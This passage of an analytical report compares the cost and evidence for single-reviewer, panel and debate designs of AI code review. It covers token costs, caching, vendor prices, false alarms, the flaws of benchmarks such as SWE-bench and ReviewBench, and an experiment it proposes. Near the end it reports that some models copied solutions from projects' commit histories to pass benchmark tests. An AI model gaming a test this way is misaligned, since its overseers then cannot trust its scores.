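The debate costs so much mainly because the agents read the same code nine times, which accounts for 180,000 of the 207,000 input tokens. Without caching, a debate with n agents and R rounds costs at least n × R times as much as one reviewer, and the messages add to that. Messages make up a larger share of the cost when the change is small. With 1,000 tokens of code instead of 20,000, the same debate costs 13.5 times as much as one reviewer. Their share also rises in larger groups, because the number of messages the agents read grows with the square of n. Ten agents would read 900,000 tokens in three rounds, a third of them messages.

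The cost of using a reviewer and a critic is harder to predict because it depends on how soon they agree. In Qiu and Gill's design, they may stop after one exchange or continue for five. For the same pull request, reviewing a single version of the code with Astra therefore costs about $0.41 to $2.36, and each edit starts a new exchange.

The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of design. Three independent reviewers on Sol cost about the same as one on Astra, so a team could instead spend the money on a better single reviewer. Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, tested the previous version of Astra for CodeRabbit. It caught 61.3% of known bugs, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost 2.5 times as much per token. The gap was wider on harder reviews that involved several files (57.1% to 47.6%). These are early results from a company that sells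 reviews, but they suggest that the more expensive model is worth considering mainly for changes that affect several files.

Prices also change quickly. OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for Astra in September, and the November price was 20% lower. The multiples in the table should stay accurate longer than the dollar amounts.

### Caching, tool calls and hidden reasoning

The basic formula uses the full price for every repeated reading of the code. With prompt caching, providers can store text that a model has recently processed and charge less when the same text is sent again. Astra's price for cached input is $0.40 per million tokens, a 95% discount.

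If caching means that only the first reading of the code is charged at full price, the debate costs $0.80 instead of $2.02, and the three independent reviewers with a merger cost $0.37 instead of $0.82. A single reviewer reads the code only once, so it still costs $0.20. Caching therefore cuts the debate from 10 to 4 times the cost of a single reviewer, and the three reviewers with a merger from 4.1 to 1.8 times.

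Caching may save less in a real system. The prompts have to begin with identical text, so a specialist's instructions should come after the code. If several reviewers start at the same time, the code may not be in the cache yet, and every request may be billed at full price. Models from different companies can't share a cache, which makes a mixed panel more expensive than its token count suggests. Some providers also charge extra for storing the text.

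Tool calls push the bill up again. A reviewer that searches the codebase makes a new call to the model after each search and rereads everything it has collected. If it uses tools T times and each result is t tokens long, it reads

input = (T + 1) × A + t × T(T + 1)/2

Ten searches that return 2,000 tokens each raise a single reviewer's input from 20,000 tokens to 330,000, which is more than the whole debate used without tools. Most of that input is repeated, so caching would cut its cost with Astra from $2.64 to $0.44.

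The cost of hidden reasoning is harder to reduce. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its visible answer, and Thorelli and Al-Hossami count these as billable output. The table compares the designs at Astra's prices, without tools, assuming that each 1,000-token answer takes another 9,000 tokens of reasoning that the other agents don't see.

| Assumptions | One reviewer | Three reviewers and a merger | Debate |
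|---|---|---|---|
| No caching, no hidden reasoning | $0.20 | $0.82 | $2.02 |
| Caching of the code | $0.20 | $0.37 | $0.80 |
| Hidden reasoning | $0.56 | $2.26 | $5.26 |
| Both | $0.56 | $1.81 | $4.04 |

Each agent's reasoning is new text, so caching doesn't reduce its cost. Under both assumptions, the debate costs about seven times as much as one reviewer.

Real reviews can use far more tokens than the example. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system processed about 120 billion tokens in 131,246 reviews, or roughly 900,000 tokens per review, of which about 16,500 were output. Around 70% were cached input, because the company uses the same base prompts in every run and lets its specialists read shared details of the change from one file. Merging the reviews adds a substantial cost, because the coordinating agent runs on expensive models, reasons at length, and wrote nearly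 half of all the output.

### What researchers measured

Li and colleagues compared single and multiple agents, counting every token that GPT-4o-mini read or wrote. Hydra Reviewer, which has 18 specialists, used an average of 47,222 tokens per review. That is about 29 times the 1,610 tokens used by a single prompt with the same instructions, and the specialists' reviews scored worse.

The multiple is well above 18 because each specialist calls the model three times. With a final call to combine the comments, a review takes about 55 calls. The calls average around 860 tokens, about half the length of the single prompt's one call.

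Of the two systems with tools, the multi-agent one used an average of 35,031 tokens per review, about 10 times the single agent's 3,667. Tool calls explain little of the difference, since the multi-agent system made only 1.7 times as many. The rest probably comes from agents rereading the patch and one another's notes at each handover. The single agent never used more than 19,248 tokens on a review, little more than half the multi-agent average. The multi-agent maximum was 200,193, so a team that budgets from the average could be surprised by the bill for a single review.

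The dollar amounts are small despite these large multiples. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, Hydra Reviewer's 47,222 tokens would cost between 9 and 47 cents, depending on how many were output tokens, and the single prompt's 1,610 would cost less than 2 cents. Even 29 times the price may be acceptable for reviewing a change to a payment system if the extra agents find more bugs.

Qiu and Gill's multiple of 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified has a different baseline from Li and colleagues' much higher multiple. Qiu and Gill compared Adversarial Review with a coding agent that explored the project and wrote a patch without any review, so planning, reviewing and revising added about 3.5 times as many tokens as the original work took. Li and colleagues compared one review with another and left out the tokens used to write the code.

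Adversarial Review resolved 18 more of the 500 issues. If the multiple of 3.5 holds for the whole run, each additional resolved issue used as many tokens as about 97 unreviewed attempts (500 × 3.5 / 18). This estimate is rough because the gain of 18 is uncertain and the researchers compare median tokens per task, which may hide a few tasks that used far more.

Qiu and Gill argue that their method lies on the "Pareto frontier" of all three of their benchmarks, which means that no other method they tested was both cheaper and better. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the method with the highest score is always on that frontier, whatever it costs. They also say that the extra review may be wasted on easy tasks, and suggest calling the reviewer and critic only when the coding agent is uncertain or the patch touches high-risk code.

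### Prices and waiting times

Help Net Security reports the median costs and times from GitHub's tests of its three tiers. Cloudflare publishes figures for its system, and GitLab's *Agentic code reviews for $0.25 each* (2026) announces a flat price. Anthropic's Code Review cost $15 to $25 on average at its launch in March 2026, according to Help Net Security. The last column multiplies each price by 500 reviews, which is only a rough budget where the price is a median.

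| Reviewer | Cost per review | Typical wait | 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Lite | $0.19 | 4 minutes | $95 |
| GitLab | $0.25 | Minutes | $125 |
| GitHub Balanced | $1.18 | 4 minutes | $590 |
| Cloudflare (mean) | $1.19 | 3 minutes 39 seconds | $595 |
| GitHub Max | $7.90 | 12 minutes | $3,950 |
| Anthropic at launch | $15 to $25 | Not given | $7,500 to $12,500 |

These prices can't be used to rank the designs, because each company uses different models and reviews different code. Still, using several independent reviewers can be inexpensive. GitHub Lite runs four reviewers for less than GitLab charges for one review. Even a debate can cost little with a cheap enough model. At GPT-5.6 Luna's September prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, a three-round debate on the example pull request would cost about 5 cents.

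GitHub's figures are costs in its own tests. Its customers pay in credits according to use, and GitHub (2026) told administrators in June that a deeper review would use more credits. GitLab's flat rate is easier to budget for, because a large change costs the same as a small one. In November, GitLab announced that most customers' credits would cover up to twice as much work, because of caching and fewer billed model requests. That helps with work that GitLab bills by the request, but may not lower a flat rate.

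Anthropic's launch price may no longer be a good guide either, because a team's average cost now depends on the settings it chooses. Help Net Security reports that by November, administrators could choose the review level for each repository, set how often reviews run and cap monthly spending.

Cloudflare's mean of $1.19 excludes the cost of running Kimi K2.5, which the company hosts on its own service and counts as free. Kimi processed 11.7 billion tokens of uncached input in the month, far more than all the other models combined. Another company that copied the system would have to pay for those tokens.

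The price per review also understates the price per pull request. Cloudflare reviews each pull request 2.7 times on average, because the system runs again when developers push corrections, so each one costs about $3.25. With the same number of reviews, GitHub Max would cost about $21 and take 32 minutes per pull request, which is a good reason to save it for the final check.

The wait depends mainly on how many steps must run in sequence. If every answer takes two minutes, one reviewer takes two minutes, a panel with a merger takes four and a three-round debate takes six, however many agents take part. Cloudflare stops most specialists after five minutes so that a slow one can't hold up the review. A debate that drops a slow agent has to continue without its answer.

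A few extra minutes of review time seldom matter to a developer. Cloudflare's engineers often used to wait hours for a first human review. The delay matters more to a coding agent that asks for a review after every edit and can't continue until it arrives.

### The price of one more bug

A more expensive reviewer pays off if the extra bugs it catches would have cost more than the extra reviews. The cost of each additional bug is

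cost per extra bug = extra cost per review / (serious bugs per pull request × extra recall)

GitHub estimates recall at 61% for Balanced and 67% for Max, so $6.72 more per review buys 6 points of recall. Suppose one pull request in ten contains a serious bug. Over 100 pull requests, Max costs $672 more and catches 0.6 more of the 10 serious bugs, which comes to $1,120 for each extra bug caught. The other steps are much cheaper:

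| Step | Extra cost per review | Extra recall | One serious bug in 2 pull requests | One in 10 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review to Lite | $0.19 | 57 points | $0.67 | $3.33 | $33 |
| Lite to Balanced | $0.99 | 4 points | $50 | $248 | $2,475 |
| Balanced to Max | $6.72 | 6 points | $224 | $1,120 | $11,200 |

Balanced would have caught most of the bugs that Max catches, for far less money. Max's average cost of about $118 per bug therefore understates what a team pays for each additional bug it catches by choosing Max over Balanced.

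The $1,120 is a rough guide. GitHub tested Max on different pull requests from the other two tiers, so the 6-point difference may partly reflect the code. If Max really adds 3 points, each extra bug costs $2,240, and if it adds 10, each costs $672. The recall estimates also cover issues in general, and serious bugs may be easier or harder to find. Tests or a human reviewer will catch some of the bugs that Balanced misses, so the team should count only those that would otherwise have reached users.

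It is worth paying $1,120 to prevent a bug that would break the login page for every customer, but not one that would misalign a button in an internal tool. The number of serious bugs per pull request varies just as widely, which is a reason to choose the reviewer by the risk of the change. Cloudflare does this with three levels of review, which cost an average of $0.20 for trivial changes, $0.67 for slightly larger ones and $1.68 for a full review. Giving every change a full review at $1.68 would have raised its bill by about 41%, or less if trivial changes cost less to review in full because they are short.

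In the example with hidden reasoning and no caching, debate costs $3.00 more than three independent reviewers with a merger. If a missed serious bug costs $1,000 and one pull request in ten has one, then by the same calculation debate breaks even when it raises recall by 3 percentage points. The token price is therefore not much of an obstacle for important code, but no experiment on code has reliably shown such a gain over independent reviewers.

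### Time lost to false alarms

An AI reviewer's mistakes can cost more than its tokens. GitLab estimates that 15 minutes of a senior engineer's time costs about $25, and claims on that basis that its $0.25 review is 99% cheaper than a human one. This assumes that nobody spends time on what the AI reports.

A false alarm could also plausibly take a developer 15 minutes to investigate. Help Net Security describes a Forescout study of networking software in which researchers spent about 80 hours validating 312 candidate vulnerabilities found by automated analysis, or about 15 minutes each, and confirmed 99. Many false alarms in ordinary code review will take less time to investigate than a suspected vulnerability.

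GitHub Balanced produces just over one finding per review, and 75% of its findings identify real issues. A developer sees a false alarm in about one in four reviews. At $25 each, false alarms cost about $6.25 per review, more than five times the $1.18 cost of the review itself.

Max leaves about two findings per review, and a slightly smaller share of them are correct, so its false alarms cost at least $12.50 per review. Adding the difference in false-alarm costs to the extra $6.72 raises the price of each additional serious bug from $1,120 to about $2,160. If developers can dismiss a false alarm in three minutes, that price is about $1,330.

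Given these costs, debate looks more useful for filtering out false alarms than for finding bugs. In the example, the savings cover the extra $3.00 if debate removes one false alarm in every eight reviews. But debate can also dismiss real bugs, as it did in Widyasari and colleagues' mock court, and dismissing one that costs $1,000 cancels the savings from removing 40 false alarms.

A verifier does the same job for less. With the same amount of hidden reasoning, a verifier that reads the code and one finding costs about $0.57 on Astra, so checking three findings costs $1.70, and the total rises with each additional finding. Anthropic's charges also rise with the number of issues to verify, so a team pays for its reviewers' false alarms even when the verifier removes them all before a developer sees them.

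## What the benchmarks can and cannot show

The estimated cost of finding each extra bug is only as reliable as the recall figures behind it, and those can change a great deal when someone else compiles the list of bugs. Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, reported that its tool caught 82% of the bugs in a benchmark it had designed. According to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, a competitor, Augment Code, later tested the tool on the same five repositories and found that it caught 45%.

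Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* suggests one reason the same tool can score differently on two benchmarks. Greptile traced 50 bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs, and checked only whether a tool caught those bugs. Augment added other problems that people found in the same pull requests. A tool that catches 41 of the 50 original bugs scores 82%. If the expanded list has 50 more problems and the tool catches 4 of them, its score falls to 45%.

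The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of the designs. Greptile's catch rate doesn't count false alarms unrelated to the target bug, so a panel that reports everything would score well. Adding a verifier could only lower the panel's score, even if developers much preferred the result.

### Bugs that somebody inserted

When researchers insert bugs into code, they know in advance which bugs a reviewer should find. Qodo put 580 issues into 100 merged pull requests and compared eight review tools. Its own tool came first, with an F1 of 60.1%. DeepSource objects that a language model invented the issues, so they aren't bugs that developers wrote and shipped.

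A model asked to damage a correct version of the shop function might well produce the bug in line 6, by making a division round down instead of up. It is less likely to produce a function that ignores a rule about sold-out products, because that mistake comes from misunderstanding the request. Inserted bugs therefore tend to favor a reviewer that reads the diff closely over one that devotes its effort to searching the rest of the codebase. If the original pull request already had a real bug that isn't on the list, finding it may be scored as a false alarm.

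The reviewer may also have been trained on the same kind of bug, as CriticGPT was, or its prompt may happen to fit the inserted bugs, as in Song's experiment.

### Comments that people made

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses comments that people wrote during real reviews. Kumar scored repositories, mainly on how many of their review comments had substance, and dropped those below 60 out of 100. From the rest, Kumar collected about 3,000 recently merged pull requests. Of these, 700 had at least two substantive human comments, changed at least one file that wasn't a test, and had no more than 30% of their comments from AI. Kumar ranked the 700 by features such as the depth of the discussion and the complexity of the change, and kept 350 from 65 repositories.

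People commented on every pull request in this benchmark, so it can't show whether a reviewer stays quiet when a change is sound. A team whose pull requests are mostly fine would want to know that before choosing between one reviewer and eight.

A model grader gives each AI comment one of three labels. A confirmed comment raises the same issue as a human one, a plausible comment is correct but matches no human comment, and a fabricated comment is wrong or refers to code that isn't there. The score for a pull request is then

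score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × similarity + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabricated share − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess plausible

Similarity measures how closely the matched comments agree in meaning, and efficiency is the share of AI comments that the grader confirms. The last term applies when more than 70% of the comments are plausible.

In a pull request where people raised four issues, reviewer A might report only one of them, while reviewer B reports the same one plus four real bugs that people missed. Both have a recall of 25%, but B's efficiency is 20% instead of 100%, which lowers its score by 0.04. B's score drops a little further because 80% of its comments are plausible, which is over the limit of 70%. B therefore scores lower than A despite finding five times as many real problems. Kumar accepts that human reviews aren't exhaustive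 and doesn't treat plausible comments as inventions. The limit probably exists to stop reviewers from padding their reports with true but trivial comments, but it also penalizes a panel that finds more than people did.

Scores from different papers on this benchmark are hard to reconcile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 29.7% of the human-flagged issues in Kumar's main test. At that recall, even perfect precision would give an F1 of only 0.458, yet Qiu and Gill report 0.495 for a single reviewer running on the older Sonnet 4.5. Either their reviewer had more to read or they counted matches more generously.

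Kumar gave each model between 2,000 and 2,500 tokens, with changes from at most four files, although the median pull request in the collection changes six. A model had almost no chance of matching a person's comment on a file it never saw. Kumar's finding that no model caught more than 31% of the issues is therefore a poor guide to how well a current reviewer that can open the whole project would perform.

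All eight of Kumar's models scored lower when they received surrounding code along with the diff, and Kumar recommends showing reviewers only the diff. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better when it could search a codebase and run code. Both results may be right, because a program chose the excerpts Kumar added, while GPT-5 could look for what it needed. A benchmark with fixed excerpts can't measure the main advantage that supporters of verifiers and evidence-based debate claim for those designs.

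### GitHub's list of known issues

GitHub's ReviewBench has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. Help Net Security reports that GitHub gathered candidate findings from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged duplicates, and judged the rest against a shared set of criteria. The languages and repository sizes match those on GitHub, but GitHub included proportionally fewer tiny changes than developers make, so the average result may not apply to a team that mostly merges small edits.

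GitHub scores each reviewer in two ways. The "grounded" scores count only issues on the list, while the "augmented" scores also credit other findings that an AI judge considers valid. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes a third method, used in a separate LangChain benchmark that is also called ReviewBench. This method counts a correct finding outside the list towards precision but not recall.

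The table shows one review scored in all three ways. The pull request has 10 listed issues. The reviewer reports 8 findings, of which 4 are on the list, 3 are real but unlisted, and 1 is wrong. The augmented score is calculated as if the 3 real but unlisted findings were added to the list.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| LangChain's method | 88% | 40% | 55% |
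| Augmented | 88% | 54% | 67% |

GitHub compares systems mainly by grounded recall, so the source of the bug list matters a lot. A reviewer has an advantage if the list includes its own earlier findings. Suppose Copilot had supplied 45 of every 100 entries, and a new run caught 70% of those and 30% of the others. Its recall would be 48%. Its recall on all the real bugs would probably be lower than that but still above 30%, since the other entries would include many bugs that Copilot had already missed.

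A bug list pooled from several models' findings would favour GitHub's own panels and other systems built on those models. It would also favour panels of independent reviewers in general, because they pool findings in the same way. A debate that finds an unlisted bug by running the code gets no credit for it in grounded recall. The same bias could explain some of the 4.9 points by which GitHub's mixture of two models beat the best single-model setup, since two model families are likely to overlap with the list more than one does.

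GitHub used ReviewBench to develop its review tiers, so its results on the benchmark may be better than its results on fresh code. Scores on the public leaderboard may also be inflated. After a system's first entry, GitHub publishes a new score only if it beats the old one, and a team that submits often enough will eventually have a lucky run.

Users can choose how much recall matters through the Fβ score, which generalises F1:

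Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β of 2 favours recall and a β of 0.5 favours precision. The ranking of a cautious single reviewer and a more talkative panel can depend on this number alone:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious single reviewer | 80% | 40% | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Panel | 50% | 60% | 52% | 55% | 58% |

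An F1 score one or two points higher is therefore very little help to a payments team or an overloaded team deciding which reviewer to buy.

### How far to trust a model grader

Both SWE-PRBench and ReviewBench need a model to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same bug. Kumar reports that SWE-PRBench's grader has an agreement of 0.75 on a scale called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

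kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kumar took 30 comments, ten with each of the grader's three labels, and had them labelled again without showing the grader's verdicts. The new labels matched on 25 of the 30 (83.3%). Chance alone would produce 33.3% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.75 (0.5 / 0.667). With only 30 comments, the plausible range for kappa is about 0.55 to 0.95. Kumar doesn't say who did the relabelling, which weakens the figure as evidence that the grader agrees with independent human reviewers. On a larger sample of 127 comments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 78.7% of the time, a kappa of 0.616.

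Random grading mistakes make designs look more alike than they are. If 75% of one design's findings are real and 65% of another's, a grader that misjudges one finding in six would mark 67% and 60% as real, shrinking the gap from ten points to about seven. Mistakes that depend on how a comment is written are more dangerous because they can make the worse design rank first. A finding that has survived a debate may come with a polished argument, which a grader could mistake for evidence.

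Li and colleagues had graders judge the reviews directly instead of comparing them with human comments, because those are often unclear, irrelevant or incomplete. They relied on earlier studies for evidence that such graders agree with experts. Their own correlations with developers, 0.395 to 0.684, are for different graders, which counted problems in the revised code. Squared, these values mean that the developers' counts account for between 16% and 47% of the variation in the graders' counts. A grader could also consistently count twice as many problems as people do without lowering the correlation.

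Li and colleagues made these graders from the instructions for Hydra Reviewer's 18 specialists. Any unfair advantage this created should have helped Hydra Reviewer too, so its poor results are a little more convincing.

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark can't separate the effect of a design from the effect of its prompt. If researchers tune only one design, the comparison mostly measures the tuning. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than expected in the first test by Hollon's team, who then gave it a more structured prompt and more reasoning, but no new tools. On 20 tasks, it then scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, which kept the original setup. Qiu and Gill's debate design moved from last place to first after a similar change.

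### Whether developers changed the code

Companies can avoid reference lists by watching what developers do after a review, as GitHub and OpenAI do. Martian's *code review benchmark* combines a fixed set of 50 pull requests with an online test, which Martian updates continuously so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

Unlike a list, this measure shows whether a person thought a comment was worth acting on. But it favors comments that are easy to act on. A developer may fix a misspelled variable name in ten seconds but postpone fixing a bug where two processes write to the same record, because that would take a week. A reviewer that reports only spelling mistakes would then score higher than one that reports only bugs like this. The measure may also count changes the developer would have made anyway, and any reviewer would get an excellent score if a coding agent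 acted on every comment.

The result does not account for bugs that nobody reported, so it is closer to precision than to recall. It favors a single cautious reviewer or a panel with a strict vote. When only one of several independent reviewers notices a rare bug, that raises their score little.

### Whether hidden tests pass

Tests seem more objective, and several results in favour of reviewers and debate depend on them. Qiu and Gill measured debate on SWE-bench Verified, and GitHub tested its Rubber Duck reviewer on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and no longer recommends either.

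OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models often failed to solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set of 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond what the task described. For example, a problem from the mathematics library sympy described one fault, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

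These flaws could hide some of the benefit of a review. Without a review, Qiu and Gill's agent failed on 142 problems. If those included all 82 flawed ones, a review could have fixed only about 60, and debate's net gain of 18 would be a large share of them.

OpenAI's other finding points the opposite way. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems, which means those problems were in their training data. This distorts comparisons between designs less than it distorts raw scores, because designs that use the same model have the same memorised material. But a design that writes more text gives the model more chances to reproduce a memorised fix. When Qiu and Gill's critic pointed straight to the right function in matplotlib, it may have worked out the cause or recognised the bug from training.

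OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted audit put the share at 27.4%, and a separate check by engineers put it at 34.1%. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. That range is lower, but still far larger than the gains GitHub reported for Rubber Duck.

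Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. It matters especially for reviewers, since a large part of their job is to notice what a change leaves out. If the program passes without the missing part, a reviewer that spots the omission does not raise the score.

Agents can also find the answer in the project itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. With more agents searching the repository, a design has more chances to copy a solution.

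Even a sound test covers only part of what a reviewer looks for. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to judge patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that, among 296 AI patches in three projects, maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, some for poor style and some because they didn't fix the problem. The models were older than today's, and the maintainers' judgments are an imperfect standard too, since they approved only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. Still, if a review turned a working patch into one that a maintainer would merge, the SWE-bench score would not improve.

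The audits matter less for results on programming contest problems, such as Qiu and Gill's ten-point gain from adding a critic and Xiang and colleagues' results with reviewers from other model families. Contest problems normally state the exact form of the input and output, so their tests are less likely to require something the problem never mentioned.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

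No published experiment compares one long review, independent reviewers and debate on real pull requests with the same current model and the same budget. Researchers could run one with the following four arms:

| Arm | How it spends the budget |
|---|---|
| One long review | A single fresh-context reviewer keeps searching until the budget runs out |
| Independent reviewers | Several sessions review the code separately, and a verifier checks the pooled findings |
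| Debate | The same number of sessions read and challenge one another's findings, and the same verifier checks the result |
| Revision alone | The sessions revise their reviews as often as the debaters do, but never see one another's |

The fourth arm is the control that Bertalanič and Fortuna used. The budget should weight tokens by their price, because the models in a debate reread a lot of cached text, which is billed at a steep discount. The researchers should also try several budgets, because a debate may need more money than a single review before it can work at all.

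Every arm should have the same tools and the same amount of prompt tuning on a separate set of pull requests. No agent should edit the code until scoring ends, so that debate doesn't get the extra attempts it had in Qiu and Gill's full procedure.

The pull requests should come from private projects, so that no model has trained on them, and should be old enough, say a year, for bugs to have surfaced. The agents shouldn't be able to see anything written after the pull request opened. The main list would consist of bugs that developers later fixed and traced back to the change. That list doesn't depend on what an AI reviewer noticed, but it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Engineers who don't know which arm produced a finding should therefore check every finding that isn't on the list, with a failing test where they can write one. The sample also needs pull requests with no known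 bugs, to count false alarms on ordinary work.

The researchers could avoid the problem with F1 by comparing recall at the same number of false alarms per pull request. They would then need a lot of bugs. For two arms that review the same code, the number required is roughly

bugs needed = 7.84 × d / g²

where d is the share of bugs that only one of the two arms finds and g is the difference in recall that the researchers want to detect. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the arms disagree on 20% of the bugs, detecting a five-point difference takes about 630 bugs. Detecting three points, which is where debate would break even in the earlier example of a $1,000 bug, takes about 1,740.

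Those numbers are much larger than the 100 pull requests Qiu and Gill used to score their reviews. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 manually verified pull requests, so a collection of about the right size is possible. However, these pull requests come from GitHub, and current models may have been trained on them.

GitHub is best placed to run the experiment, since it has already compared panels at equal budgets and tested them on live pull requests. It would have to add the debate and the long single review to the comparison, and wait for bugs to surface instead of estimating recall.
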